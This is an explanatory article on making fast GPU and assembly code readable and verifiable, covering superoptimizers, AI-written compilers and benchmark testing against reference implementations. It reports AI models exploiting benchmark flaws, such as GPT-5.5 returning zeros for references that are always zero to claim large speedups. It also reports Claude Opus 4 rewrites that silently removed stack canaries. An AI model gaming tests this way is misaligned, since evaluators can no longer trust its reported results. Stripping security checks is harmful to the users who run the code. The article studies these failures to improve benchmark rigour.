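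Trying other tile sizes generally can't close the remaining gap, because much of it comes from the compiler. On one indexing operation, cuTile's compiled code executed 17 times as many instructions as Triton's because the cuTile compiler had guarded divisions against negative numbers, which could never occur there. Cui and colleagues traced the problem by disassembling the machine code, so even when the source is readable, a programmer may have to inspect the machine code to find out why a kernel is slow.

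### SLOTHY: the same idea for assembly

Programmers who write assembly for ordinary processors have the same problem, because the instruction order that makes sense to a reader is rarely the fastest. *Fast and Clean* (Abdulrahman, Becker and colleagues, 2024) presents SLOTHY, a tool that reorders assembly code, mainly for cryptography, to suit a particular processor. The programmer writes clean code with named macros for repeated steps, and SLOTHY then finds a faster schedule and chooses a register for each value. Someone still has to give the tool a model of each processor.

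SLOTHY hands the problem to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. Suppose the code contains these three instructions, where the third needs the results of the other two:

```
I1:  a = x * c
I2:  b = high_half(x * d)
I3:  a = a - b * m
```

The solver assigns each instruction a whole number for its position in the program. The positions must all differ, and I3 must come after I1 and I2. If a multiplication takes several cycles, the solver must leave a gap after it, for example by requiring that I3's position exceed I1's by more than 3. It can fill the gap with other instructions that don't depend on the multiplication's result. The solver also assigns each result exactly one register, and two values can't share a register while both are still in use. SLOTHY can also move an instruction into the previous or next round of a loop.

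Afterwards, the tool maps which instruction feeds which in the old and new code and checks that the two maps match. Abdulrahman and colleagues stress that this check is useful but not formal verification. But Amazon's cryptographic library now includes SLOTHY-optimized routines with full proofs. The table shows running times in processor cycles. ML-KEM is an encryption scheme and ML-DSA is a signature scheme, both designed to resist quantum computers, and X25519 is a common method for agreeing on a secret key.

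| Routine and Arm processor | Clean assembly | Earlier expert assembly | Clean assembly after SLOTHY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM transform, Cortex-A55 | 1,914 | 1,245 | 891 |
| ML-KEM transform, Cortex-A72 | 1,307 | 1,200 | 932 |
| ML-DSA transform, Cortex-M55 | 3,602 | 2,017 | 2,037 |
| X25519, Cortex-A55 | 265,739 | 143,849 | 139,752 |

SLOTHY more than halved the running time of the clean ML-KEM code on the Cortex-A55, and the result beat the expert version by 28%. On the Cortex-M55, its ML-DSA code was 1% slower than the earlier code but only a seventh of the size.

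These results come close to removing the conflict between speed and readability, because people can read and test the clean version and run the fast one. But SLOTHY's job is fairly narrow. The programmer still chooses the instructions and decides how to group the stages of the transform, and the tool doesn't have to divide work among thousands of threads.

### Does separation remove the conflict on GPUs?

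A schedule can itself become unreadable. The 11-line schedule for the photo filter would take thousands of lines to write in C, and it mixes several strategies across the 99 stages. In Halide this does little harm, because a bad schedule should only make the program slow or stop it, so people need to understand the schedule only to learn from it or adapt it. In TLX or CuTe DSL, a misplaced barrier can corrupt the result, so somebody has to check the schedule too. Whether a mistake in the schedule can change the answer matters more for safety than whether the schedule is written separately.

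New hardware also keeps requiring arrangements that existing abstractions weren't designed to express. *TLX* (Guan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how the number of threads that cooperate on one tensor-core instruction has grown over four chip designs, from 8 to 32, then 128, and finally 256 spread across two blocks. A Triton program describes the work of one block as a single sequence, so it has no natural way to split warps into producers and consumers or to pair blocks. The compiler has to find these arrangements, and programmers either wait until it can or move to a lower-level language.

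One reply is to automate more. *Tawa* (2025) presents a compiler that assigns producer and consumer roles automatically on chips of the H100's generation, which Triton's compiler did not do at the time. But Guan and colleagues argue that compilers often can't infer such decisions in a reasonable time. Their alternative, TLX, keeps ordinary Triton for the regular parts of a kernel and lets programmers write the roles and barriers explicitly where they matter. This keeps more of the code readable than a full rewrite in CUDA would, but it again allows the synchronization mistakes that Triton had ruled out. In a survey of 127 students on a GPU course, TLX compared well with other systems for such low-level tasks, but the survey covered programming in these systems and didn't test whether a reader could spot a missing barrier.

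Some optimizations don't fit into a schedule because they change the arithmetic. The B200's tensor cores are twice as fast as the H100's, but its unit for computing exponentials is no faster per clock cycle, so exponentials became a bottleneck in attention. Zadouri and colleagues calculate some of them with a polynomial approximation on other hardware units, and they skip some rescaling steps. Under the definition above, the polynomial belongs to the algorithm, but adding it there makes the algorithm describe the peculiarities of one chip as well as attention. The alternative is to keep the plain formula as a separate reference and accept that the fast kernel matches it only approximately.

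Finally, AI agents can work below the level people find readable, writing PTX directly or even replacing the Triton compiler. In the TileCas experiments described earlier, agents got their best results by moving between a tile language and low-level code. But lower-level code isn't always faster. *PTXBench* (2026) compared kernels that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model since superseded, wrote in Triton and in CUDA with PTX. On the H100, the best matrix multiplications were about equally fast. On the newer B200, the best Triton kernel for attention's backward pass (the part used in training) reached 0.51 times the baseline's speed, compared with 0.20 for CUDA with PTX. For the causal version, the model produced no correct CUDA–PTX kernel. This may be because the training data contained little low-level code for such a new chip. If so, Triton's advantage may shrink as models improve.

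Agents can also find speedups without leaving the tile language. *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad et al., 2026) used agents to improve the Triton kernels that PyTorch's compiler generates, leaving calls to cuBLAS and cuDNN untouched. On KernelBench, the resulting programs averaged 1.40 times the speed of the compiler's own version for single operations, but only 1.07 times for complete models. A company that wants a larger speedup may let its agents write lower-level code, but it then loses the readable layer for those kernels unless someone keeps a matching Triton version up to date.

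## Superoptimizers, autotuners and AI compilers

Methods for generating fast code differ in what they leave for a person to read. An autotuner times variants of a program and keeps the best settings, so it leaves a table of parameters. A superoptimizer searches for the fastest instruction sequence equivalent to a given one, and leaves a short sequence with no explanation. A language model can write or rewrite a whole program, which a person can then read in full.

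### Autotuning

The variants of a Triton matrix multiplication might differ in tile height, width and depth, and in the number of warps. Four options for each make 256 variants, few enough to time them all. Other autotuners choose which of a compiler's optimization passes to run on a program, and in what order. *Synergy-Guided Compiler Auto-Tuning of Nested LLVM Pass Pipelines* (2025) points out that exhaustive search is infeasible for this problem. Twenty passes can run in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders.

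Language models can also choose which transformations to apply from a list. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this using the model as a selector. It is fairly safe because every option is a valid transformation, but the model can't discover an optimization that isn't on the list.

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of what a reader sees after tuning. Magellan is a Google system in which a language model writes decision rules for a compiler and an autotuner sets the numbers in them. The example is a rule for inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body. The compiler inlines a function if its estimated cost is below a threshold, which bonuses raise. The table shows six of the rule's ten parameters.

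| Parameter | Allowed range | Model's initial value | Tuned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base threshold | 10–200 | 60 | 200 |
| Penalty for each call inside the function | 5–50 | 15 | 13 |
| Bonus for each constant argument | 0–100 | 40 | 68 |
| Bonus for a call inside a loop | 0–100 | 40 | 12 |
| Bonus for vector instructions | 0–100 | 30 | 97 |
| Multiplier for frequently executed calls | 1–10 | 3 | 10 |

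A reader can tell what each number does but not why 97 is better than 90. The table is still useful because it shows that two of the values ended up at the top of their allowed range, so a wider range might have given a faster result.

### Searching for instruction sequences

Massalin introduced the superoptimizer in 1987. It tried every sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until it found one that behaved like the original program. This works only for very short programs, because each extra instruction multiplies the number of candidates. STOKE, which Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken presented in 2013, instead makes random changes to a program, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one. It scores each new program on correctness and speed and usually keeps the improvements.

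*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that treats the search as a game in which a neural network builds a program one instruction at a time. The game rewards correct output and short or fast programs. The researchers applied AlphaDev to routines that sort three, four or five numbers, which larger sorting functions call constantly. Its routine for three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version, and its routine for five had 42 instead of 46. For four numbers, it only matched the human version. A STOKE-style search did much worse when it started from scratch, but it matched AlphaDev on these routines when it started from a nearly optimal program.

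### The instruction that AlphaDev removed

Call the three numbers a, b and c. After the first 11 instructions of the sorting routine, four registers hold these values:

```
P = a
Q = min(a, max(b, c))
R = the largest of the three
S = min(b, c)
```

R is finished, so the program only has to put Q and S in order. The human version does this in four instructions:

```
P = Q                  # AlphaDev removes this line
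compare Q with S
if Q >= S:  P = S
if Q <  S:  Q = S
```

The last three instructions write P, Q and R to memory, in that order. The first line is unnecessary, even though P should end up with the smallest number and a might be the largest. If Q is at least S, the program overwrites P anyway. If Q is less than S, Q is smaller than both b and c, so it can't have come from `max(b, c)` and must be a, which P already holds.

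The shorter program is also easier to break. If somebody changes `>=` to `>`, the 18-instruction version still sorts everything, but the 17-instruction version turns 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2. The changed 17-instruction version would still pass a test on all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, counts 13 possible orderings of three numbers when ties are included, and the changed program fails on only one of them.

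DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), describes AlphaDev's move as one that "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". It confused at least one specialist, the C library author Justine. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (2023), Justine translated a published fragment into 13 lines of working assembly and found that it turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 3. Justine's explanation was that the fragment works only if the last two numbers are already in order, but 1 and 2 were in order. The comparisons in the translation run the wrong way, and it even turns 1, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 1.

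Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind worked out what the assembly did and rewrote it in C++ for libc++, a widely used standard library. The C++ code puts the trick in a small helper function, and a comment states that the last two values must already be in order, a condition the assembly leaves implicit. In Justine's plain C translation, the routine for three numbers calls this helper once and the routine for five calls it three times. For five numbers, the team started from a 43-instruction program because it led to more efficient C++ than the 42-instruction one. The new library code was readable and still up to 70% faster on sequences of five and about 1.7% faster on sequences of more than 250,000.

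Mankowitz and colleagues reported a brute-force proof, covering about 10^32 programs, that 17 instructions was the minimum, but Neri found a branch-free program with 15 instructions and a looping program with 14. AlphaDev used only a subset of the processor's instructions, so the proof probably covered only that subset. Neri also wrote a straightforward C version that recent compilers turn into 18 instructions, and AlphaDev's routine took 6% to 29% longer to run than that version.

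The benefit also depends on the program around the routine. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) found only limited gains when quicksort used these routines on random arrays. Justine's sorting function ran about 7% faster without the routines.

### Language models that rewrite assembly

According to *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), earlier superoptimizers relied on formal verification, which restricted them to small programs without loops. The paper's system handles programs that contain loops and average 130 lines of assembly. It receives a C program and the assembly that gcc, a standard compiler, produces at its highest optimization level, and must write a faster version.

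Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to speed up assembly code produced by gcc. The reward was zero if the new program failed any test, and otherwise equal to the speedup. On 200 programs kept out of training, the model's output passed all tests 95% of the time and averaged 1.46 times the speed of gcc's code. Taking the fastest correct program out of eight attempts raised the average to 1.93 times. Without gcc's assembly to start from, the model produced no program that compiled, so it couldn't replace a compiler.

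Some of the rewrites are easy to read. In one example, Claude Opus 4 replaced a loop that counts the 1s in a binary number with a single instruction, `popcnt`. A reader can check this change by looking up the instruction. But most programs combine several changes, and the prompt forbids comments, which could have explained them.

The only evidence that a rewrite is correct is that it passes about nine tests. These cover 96.2% of lines and 87.3% of branches, but they can't reveal the loss of code that matters only when a program goes wrong. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4's successful rewrites had removed the stack canary, a stored value that a program checks to detect some memory overflows before an attacker can exploit them. No normal input triggers the check, so removing it looks like a harmless way to save time, but someone reading the assembly could notice that it was missing. Wei and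 colleagues could not separate the effects of individual changes, so it's unclear how much of the speedup came from removing such protections.

### Compiling Triton without the Triton compiler

With GPT-6 Astra, the Triton-to-PTX agent in *AI as a Compiler* produced code that ran at 0.83 to 2.23 times the speed of autotuned Triton on twelve common kernels across three generations of NVIDIA chips. Simple operations ran at about the same speed as in Triton, and convolution gained the most. GPT-6 Astra was the first model tested to match Triton on 16-bit matrix multiplication. GPT-5.4 had reached 0.73 times Triton's speed.

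The largest speedup, 3.34 times, was on a kernel for BitDelta, a method that stores some model weights as single bits. Each bit b stands for the weight 2b − 1, so 0 means −1 and 1 means +1. Triton's compiled code unpacks each bit, computes 2b − 1, converts the result to a 16-bit number and stages it in shared memory. The agent's code starts from a constant that holds two copies of the 16-bit number 1 and uses the packed bits to set their signs, so one instruction decodes two weights. It then writes them directly to memory that the tensor cores can read. Someone reading only the PTX sees bits combined with a constant, and has to know the number format to recognise the results as weights.

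An ordinary compiler normally gives the same output for the same source and settings, but the agent's output varies from run to run. Five runs on the same convolution, each with a $15 budget, gave speedups from 1.71 to 2.23, and five runs on FlashAttention gave 1.08 to 1.37. Each run produces a new program that a person or a tool has to check.

The agent seems to follow the source closely. In one test, a kernel was named ReLU and had comments calling for GELU, a different function, but the agent wrote PTX that did what the code specified. It was also correct on all the random 150-line kernels tested, none of which resembled a known algorithm.

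In a separate experiment, the system accepted only kernels that passed the numerical tests and that Volta, an equivalence checker for PTX, proved equivalent to the Triton reference. The table gives speeds relative to Triton for 16-bit kernels on the B200.

| Kernel | Tests only | Tests and proof |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matrix–vector multiplication | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 0.24 |
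| FlashAttention | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| Two-dimensional convolution | 1.35 | 0.77 |

Requiring a proof did not slow the two simplest kernels. For the others, it removed the whole advantage over Triton, because Volta did not yet support many of the instructions that make the B200 fast. An extended version can check the unrestricted output for ten of the twelve common kernels and six of ten kernels from recent papers. Neither BitDelta kernel is among those it can check, so the biggest speedup has still been checked only by tests. *AI as a Compiler* also does not claim that the extended checker is sound.

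### Compiler rules written by AI

AI can also write part of the compiler instead of the compiler's output. Magellan's inlining rule for making programs smaller has 143 lines of C++, compared with 2,115 for the handwritten rule in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. It made a large Google search program 5.23% smaller than LLVM's rule did. Across more than ten other Google programs, Magellan's readable rule reduced size by an average of 8.79%, slightly more than the 8.52% from the unreadable neural network that Google had been using for these decisions.

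As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, comparing line counts is a little unfair because LLVM's rule serves more purposes. Making programs faster was harder than making them smaller. The search stalled below LLVM's performance until a newer model continued from an older model's best rule, and the final gain was 0.61%.

The compiler checks whether inlining a function is legal before it applies the rule, so a bad rule can make a program larger or slower but not incorrect. Reading the rule is still worthwhile, because a careful reader can find a fault in the published code for smaller programs. The code subtracts penalties from the threshold and includes a check meant to keep the result from going below zero. But the threshold is an unsigned integer, which wraps around to about four billion instead of becoming negative, so the check does nothing. A penalty could therefore make the compiler inline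 almost any function and bloat the program, although with the constants in the code this would take an unusual combination of conditions.

Mistakes matter more in a pass that rewrites code. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 19 real tasks from LLVM, each requiring a small rewrite rule. In one task, a program shifts 4 (binary 100) right by x places and keeps the last bit. That bit is 1 only when x is 2, so the compiler can replace both steps with the test `x == 2`. The human developer's rule covered every power of two and numbers such as 15, whose binary digits are all 1s, but an agent's rule missed the second group.

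Such narrow rules were the most common failure, and they only leave the compiled code slower than it could be. But GPT-5.4 wrote rules that changed a program's meaning in 5 of the 19 tasks, and a smaller version of it did so in 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the human developers made no such errors. Newer models may have lower error rates. LLVM's existing tests rarely exposed the mistakes. Xu and colleagues found them by generating up to 1,000 variations of the test programs per task and checking the results with a prover.

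People can review an AI-written compiler pass once and then apply it to every program they compile. They have to check AI-written output each time, and twelve kernels on three chips already make 36 PTX programs, before anyone changes an input shape or runs the agent again. Expert review of a pass therefore covers far more programs per hour. An error in a pass can also affect more programs, since a wrong rewrite rule can corrupt any program that contains the pattern, so such rules should be proved correct as well as read. Developers may also need to review a pass again when the compiler changes. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, some of the agents' rules made the optimizer rewrite the same code endlessly.

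A trick found in one program can sometimes become a general rule. DeepMind did something similar when it turned AlphaDev's removal of an instruction into a C++ helper with a stated condition. Compiler developers could add the BitDelta decoding to Triton as a pass and review it once, but that would be worth the effort only if enough kernels used one-bit weights.

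## A readable reference implementation as the specification

Autotuners, superoptimizers and AI compilers all start from a program that already computes the right function. In machine learning, that program is often a few lines of PyTorch. It serves as the reference implementation, a simple, slow, readable program that defines what the optimized code must compute. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, define matrix multiplication like this:

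```
def forward(self, A, B):
    return torch.matmul(A, B)
```

Anyone who wants to know what the fast kernel should do can read this line instead of the kernel. But a reference R is a complete specification only together with a set of allowed inputs and a rule for comparing outputs. A kernel K is correct if

```
K(x) ≈ R(x)    for every allowed input x
```

where ≈ means that the outputs agree within the tolerance. A proof of correctness needs the same ingredients as a test.

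Lin and colleagues treat the PyTorch references in SOL-ExecBench as functional specifications, written mainly for portability, readability and coverage. Because these references may be slow, the benchmark measures speed against a separate, faster baseline. There is then no reason to complicate the references for speed, and the benchmark can adopt a tougher baseline without changing what counts as correct.

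A language model wrote these references by extracting parts of published AI models and filling in the constants. Human experts and language models then reviewed them over several rounds. Lin and colleagues also ran an AI optimizer on every candidate problem and dropped those where the optimizer could get a large speedup by exploiting an ambiguity in the definition.

### Differential testing in KernelBench

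Differential testing means running the optimized code and the reference on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. KernelBench applies it to 250 tasks: 100 single operations, such as a convolution (Level 1), 100 short sequences of operations that one kernel can often combine (Level 2), and 50 complete models (Level 3). In each task, the AI system sees a reference and a function that generates its inputs, and must write a faster replacement that gives the same output.

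The test generates five sets of random inputs, all with the shapes and number format the task prescribes. If the outputs match on all five, it measures the running time of each program over 100 runs. The speedup is the reference's average time divided by the replacement's, so KernelBench, unlike SOL-ExecBench, also uses the reference as its baseline for speed.

The score, called fast_p, is the share of tasks for which the kernel is correct and its speedup is greater than p:

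```
fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and speedup > p) / (number of tasks)
```

Suppose a system attempts four tasks. Three of its kernels are correct, with speedups of 0.8, 1.5 and 3 over the reference, and the fourth is ten times as fast as the reference but wrong. Then fast_0 is 3/4, fast_1 is 2/4 and fast_2 is 1/4. The wrong kernel counts toward none of these scores, and fast_0 is the share of kernels that are correct.

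To check whether five inputs were enough, Ouyang and colleagues also ran 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs. Fifty kernels passed every time, 19 gave wrong values every time, and the rest failed to compile, crashed or produced output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. But for each task, all the inputs had the same shape and came from the same random distribution, so the experiment shows only that testing on more inputs of the same kind adds little.

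AI systems can now pass nearly all of these tests. PyTorch's *KernelFalcon* presents an agent system that reached 100% correctness on the 250 tasks. When almost every kernel passes, most of the remaining errors are ones the reference implementations and test inputs can't reveal.

### Inputs from real use

One way to improve the test inputs is to take them from real programs. BackendBench tests AI-written Triton kernels for 271 PyTorch operators. According to Lin and colleagues, it uses PyTorch's own test suites and adds tensor shapes recorded from models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The aim is to add the kernels to PyTorch itself, where they would have to handle any inputs users pass in.

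For *FlashInfer-Bench*, Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026) ran three language models in SGLang, a working serving system, and recorded the inputs each kernel received. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,600 test inputs for 41 kernel definitions. They kept the actual values where these could affect speed or correctness, and otherwise kept only the shapes and filled them with random numbers.

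Each definition combines a plain PyTorch function with a list of dimensions, each marked as fixed or variable. One definition of matrix multiplication, for example, fixes two dimensions at 4,096 and lets the third vary. Whoever writes a kernel therefore knows which sizes the kernel may be specialized for. Varying the remaining sizes also exposes mistakes. The numerical errors that Xing and colleagues found came mainly from wrong padding calculations at large input sizes.

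Some kernels have no single correct output, because a language model usually picks its next token at random, according to calculated probabilities. For these kernels, FlashInfer-Bench derives the correct probabilities, runs the kernel many times and checks how often each token comes up. A kernel fails immediately if it picks a token that the sampling rule excludes.

### References that define the wrong thing

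Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that three of KernelBench's Level 2 reference implementations return zero for every input. GPT-5.5 returned a block of zeros for all three and recorded very large speedups.

| Operations in the reference | Why the output is always zero | GPT-5.5's speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, GroupNorm, mean | GroupNorm subtracts the mean of each group, so the overall mean is zero | 71 |
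| Matrix multiplication, maximum of each row, subtraction of the row's mean, GELU | The maximum leaves one number per row, which equals its own mean, and GELU(0) = 0 | 34 |
| Convolution, GroupNorm, min(x, 0), clamp to the range 0–1, dropout | The minimum removes everything above zero and the clamp removes everything below it | 235 |

Zhang and colleagues also test kernels on hidden inputs that are larger, smaller or negative, but no input can catch these kernels, because zero is the correct answer. The fault is in the reference, which doesn't express the work its author wanted done. In the first row, though, the mean is zero only while GroupNorm's trainable scale and shift keep their starting values. A kernel that returns zeros would generally be wrong for a trained model, but the benchmark tests untrained ones.

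These references are short and readable. A careful reader of `min(x, 0)` followed by a clamp to 0–1 could have spotted the problem without running anything. Zhang and colleagues found all three with a simple program that ran every reference on different random inputs and looked for outputs that never changed. They then excluded those three references from their scores.

KernelBench's developers had already repaired many references by then. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had excluded 43 tasks from its own tests. In some of these tasks, the output barely depended on the input. One reference took the mean of a softmax, which rescales n numbers so that they add up to 1, so the mean is always 1/n. Some recurrent networks kept a hidden state from one call to the next, so the correct output depended on how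 many times the program had already run. The lab fixed these networks by making the state an explicit input and output.

A reference can also mislead someone who does read it. One KernelBench task computes the hinge loss, a measure of error for yes-or-no predictions:

```
torch.mean(torch.clamp(1 - predictions * targets, min=0))
```

Here `predictions` is a table with 32,768 rows, one per example, and 32,768 columns, while `targets` contains one label per example, either 1 or −1. PyTorch lines up dimensions starting from the last, so it multiplies each column by a label, not each row as a reader would expect. It raises no error because the table is square. If the table had two rows and three columns, PyTorch would have stopped with an error.

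Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote a kernel that multiplies by rows. Zhang and colleagues classify it as a hack because it computes something different from the reference, which makes it wrong under the formal definition. It still passed their tests because the output is a single average over about a billion random products, which is nearly the same either way. Yet the kernel, unlike the reference, probably does what the task's author meant.

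### What the comparison leaves open

Testing code against a sound reference can still miss errors if the inputs are too limited. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) pointed out that KernelBench varied the values in its inputs but never their shapes or memory layouts. The outputs of some references also barely depended on the values. For example, `relu(x - 2)` is a sensible function, but it always returns zero if x is between 0 and 1.

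To see how much this mattered, Zhu and colleagues took three generated kernels for each Level 1 task and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write a test for each. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on a large set of kernels from an earlier project. KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

The number of those kernels that were wrong depends on which inputs the task allows. `torch.matmul` accepts matrices of any compatible size, but KernelBench's input function generates only one size per task. Zhang and colleagues keep the shapes fixed in their stricter tests because specializing for one shape is a legitimate optimization. They cite a GPT-5.5 kernel that ran at 2.2 times PyTorch's speed partly because its loop was limited to 64 channels. Such a kernel is correct for its task, though it wouldn't work as a general replacement.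 The 31 points may therefore reflect disagreement about the task as well as bugs, which is a good reason to list the allowed sizes, as FlashInfer-Bench does.

A reference implementation can also leave memory layout unspecified. When a PyTorch program transposes a matrix, PyTorch normally leaves the numbers where they are in memory and changes only the rule for finding them. A kernel that assumes each row is stored in one piece will then read the wrong numbers. The reference works with both layouts without mentioning either, so a reader may not realise that the layout needs to be specified.

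It is harder to decide how closely a kernel must follow the reference on special values. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for the cumulative product, which multiplies the numbers in a row and stores every intermediate result. Once the product reaches exactly zero, the kernel stops and leaves the rest of the row as zeros. This is correct for finite numbers, but not if an infinity or a NaN (the marker for an undefined result) comes later in the row, because multiplying either by zero gives NaN. Zhang and colleagues count this kernel as a hack too, but it would be a reasonable optimization if its users could guarantee finite inputs. The reference defines the output for NaN, but the code doesn't show whether its author cared about that case or simply inherited PyTorch's behaviour.

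Some requirements don't concern the value of the output. The most practical one is memory use, since a kernel that needs too much memory can crash a system that could have run the reference. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 28% of the correct kernels from GPT-5.5, the best model tested, had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. Repeatability is another requirement, since a sum can vary slightly from run to run if threads add their subtotals in whatever order they finish. A comparison with a tolerance accepts all of these results, but an engineer trying to reproduce a fault may need identical ones. Requirements like these have to appear next to the reference, with their own tests.

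### When people can rely on the reference

If the reference is to replace reading the kernel, someone has to read the reference carefully. For the 240 AI-written solutions that Xing and colleagues evaluated, that means 41 definitions. The reader should also study the function that generates the inputs and try a small example with unequal dimensions. Such an example would have exposed the fault in the hinge loss at once.

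The tests also have to run the same specification that people read. A comment describing a kernel can go out of date without any test failing. In FlashInfer-Bench, the PyTorch function that defines the operation also produces the expected outputs, so a change to the definition changes the test.

Making the reference independent of the code under test is harder. `torch.matmul` is readable because cuBLAS does the multiplication, but some of the FlashInfer-Bench solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also called cuBLAS. When the reference and the solution use the same library routine, a fault in that routine would affect both outputs equally, so the test would miss it. This risk is small for a routine as widely used as matrix multiplication. For an important kernel, an engineer could still check the library against three plain nested loops on a few small matrices.

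A shared misunderstanding seems more likely than a shared library fault, particularly when AI models write both programs. If a language model extracts a reference from a published model and leaves out a scaling factor, a kernel that matches the reference will pass despite the omission. The expert review in SOL-ExecBench helps because a person can compare the reference with the original model. Review by a second language model gives less protection if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

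Finally, the reference has to stay consistent with the software that uses the kernel. A developer may add an option to a model and update the fast kernel but forget the reference. Xing and colleagues guard against this by forbidding optional behaviour in a definition. If the behaviour changes, they write a new definition, and the old test results stay attached to the old definition.

A reference's results can also change when nobody edits its code. A global PyTorch setting allows `torch.matmul` to use tensor cores for 32-bit matrices, which slightly changes the results. A new version of PyTorch can change them too. FlashInfer-Bench stores a snapshot of the software environment with every test result, so engineers can at least trace such a change.

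## When an approximate result counts as correct

A GPU rounds almost every number it computes, and a faster kernel usually rounds at different steps than the reference does. It is therefore reasonable to require exact agreement only for simple operations. Of the 100 kernels that Martínez and Sorensen verified, 14, including ReLU and the maximum of a row, have specifications that require exact equality. The other 86 are correct only approximately, so someone has to decide how large a difference to accept.

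### Rounding and number formats

A floating-point number is like scientific notation in binary. It has a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a fraction that holds the digits. In FP32, the standard 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0000001 apart, but those near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore changes nothing, and the order of a calculation matters:

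```
(100,000,000 + 1) - 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
```

Fast kernels often regroup sums, so their results can differ from the reference's even if neither program contains a mistake.

Shorter formats save time and memory but round more coarsely.

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored fraction bits | Next number after 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
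| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 1.00098 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |

TF32 has 19 bits, including the sign bit. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly give it a "19-bit mantissa" (another word for the fraction). NVIDIA explains that TF32 is a mode of the tensor cores, not a storage format. The tensor cores shorten FP32 inputs to TF32 just before multiplying them, then add the products in FP32. A program can therefore have FP32 inputs and outputs and still multiply with only 10 fraction bits.

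### How tests set the tolerance

Most tests compare each output a of the kernel with the corresponding output b of the reference and require

```
|a - b| <= atol + rtol * |b|
```

A kernel's output may differ from the reference by up to the absolute tolerance, atol, plus the relative tolerance, rtol, times the size of the reference value. KernelBench sets both tolerances to 0.0001 for FP32 and 0.01 for the 16-bit formats, according to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026). If an FP32 reference returns 2, the kernel may be off by up to 0.0001 + 0.0002 = 0.0003. PyTorch's own comparison function is much stricter for FP32, with an atol of 0.00001 and an rtol of 0.0000013.

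Developers usually pick tolerances by hand, and some are very loose. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, cites a vLLM test that set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5 and missed a wrong memory offset, and a Liger-Kernel test with an absolute tolerance of 10,000. Shi also searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that developers had loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they had tightened them. This is probably because developers get annoyed when a correct kernel fails a test but don't notice when a wrong one passes.

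A better method is to measure how much correct results vary. For the BF16 and FP32 problems in SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues ran each reference repeatedly on random inputs, found the absolute tolerance it needed and multiplied that by 1.25. Each workload also has a "matched ratio", the share of outputs that must be within tolerance. This keeps a few outliers from failing a good kernel, but a kernel with a fault that affects only a few outputs could also pass.

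A calibrated tolerance works only for inputs like those in the calibration runs. For one normalization kernel, Shi found that correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on rows whose values were nearly degenerate. A tolerance wide enough for the nearly degenerate rows will miss many faults on ordinary inputs. Shi also tried setting the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of earlier errors, but this rejected between 31% and 41% of later correct runs.

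### Wrong kernels that pass

FlagGems, a library of Triton kernels, had a bug in InstanceNorm, an operation that rescales each channel of an image to a variance of about 1. InstanceNorm adds a small constant ε to the variance v to avoid dividing by zero. The kernel stores r = 1/√(v + ε) and later has to recover v from it:

```
correct:   1/r² - ε = v
FlagGems:  1/r² + ε = v + 2ε
```

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, the kernel computes 1.00002, an error of 0.00002. KernelBench's FP32 tolerance would allow ten times as much. A test that compared the variance directly would fail under PyTorch's default tolerance, but the kernel only blends the variance into a running average. If the new value has the usual weight of 0.1, the error after one call is 0.000002, which is within even PyTorch's tolerance.

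Vu and Tan, whose equivalence checker found the bug, warn that such an error can compound over millions of training steps. This one probably wouldn't, because an ordinary running average would settle at 2ε above the true value. It could still matter for a channel with very little variation. If the true variance were also 0.00001, the kernel's estimate would be three times the true value. Vu and Tan found five other bugs that tolerances had hidden.

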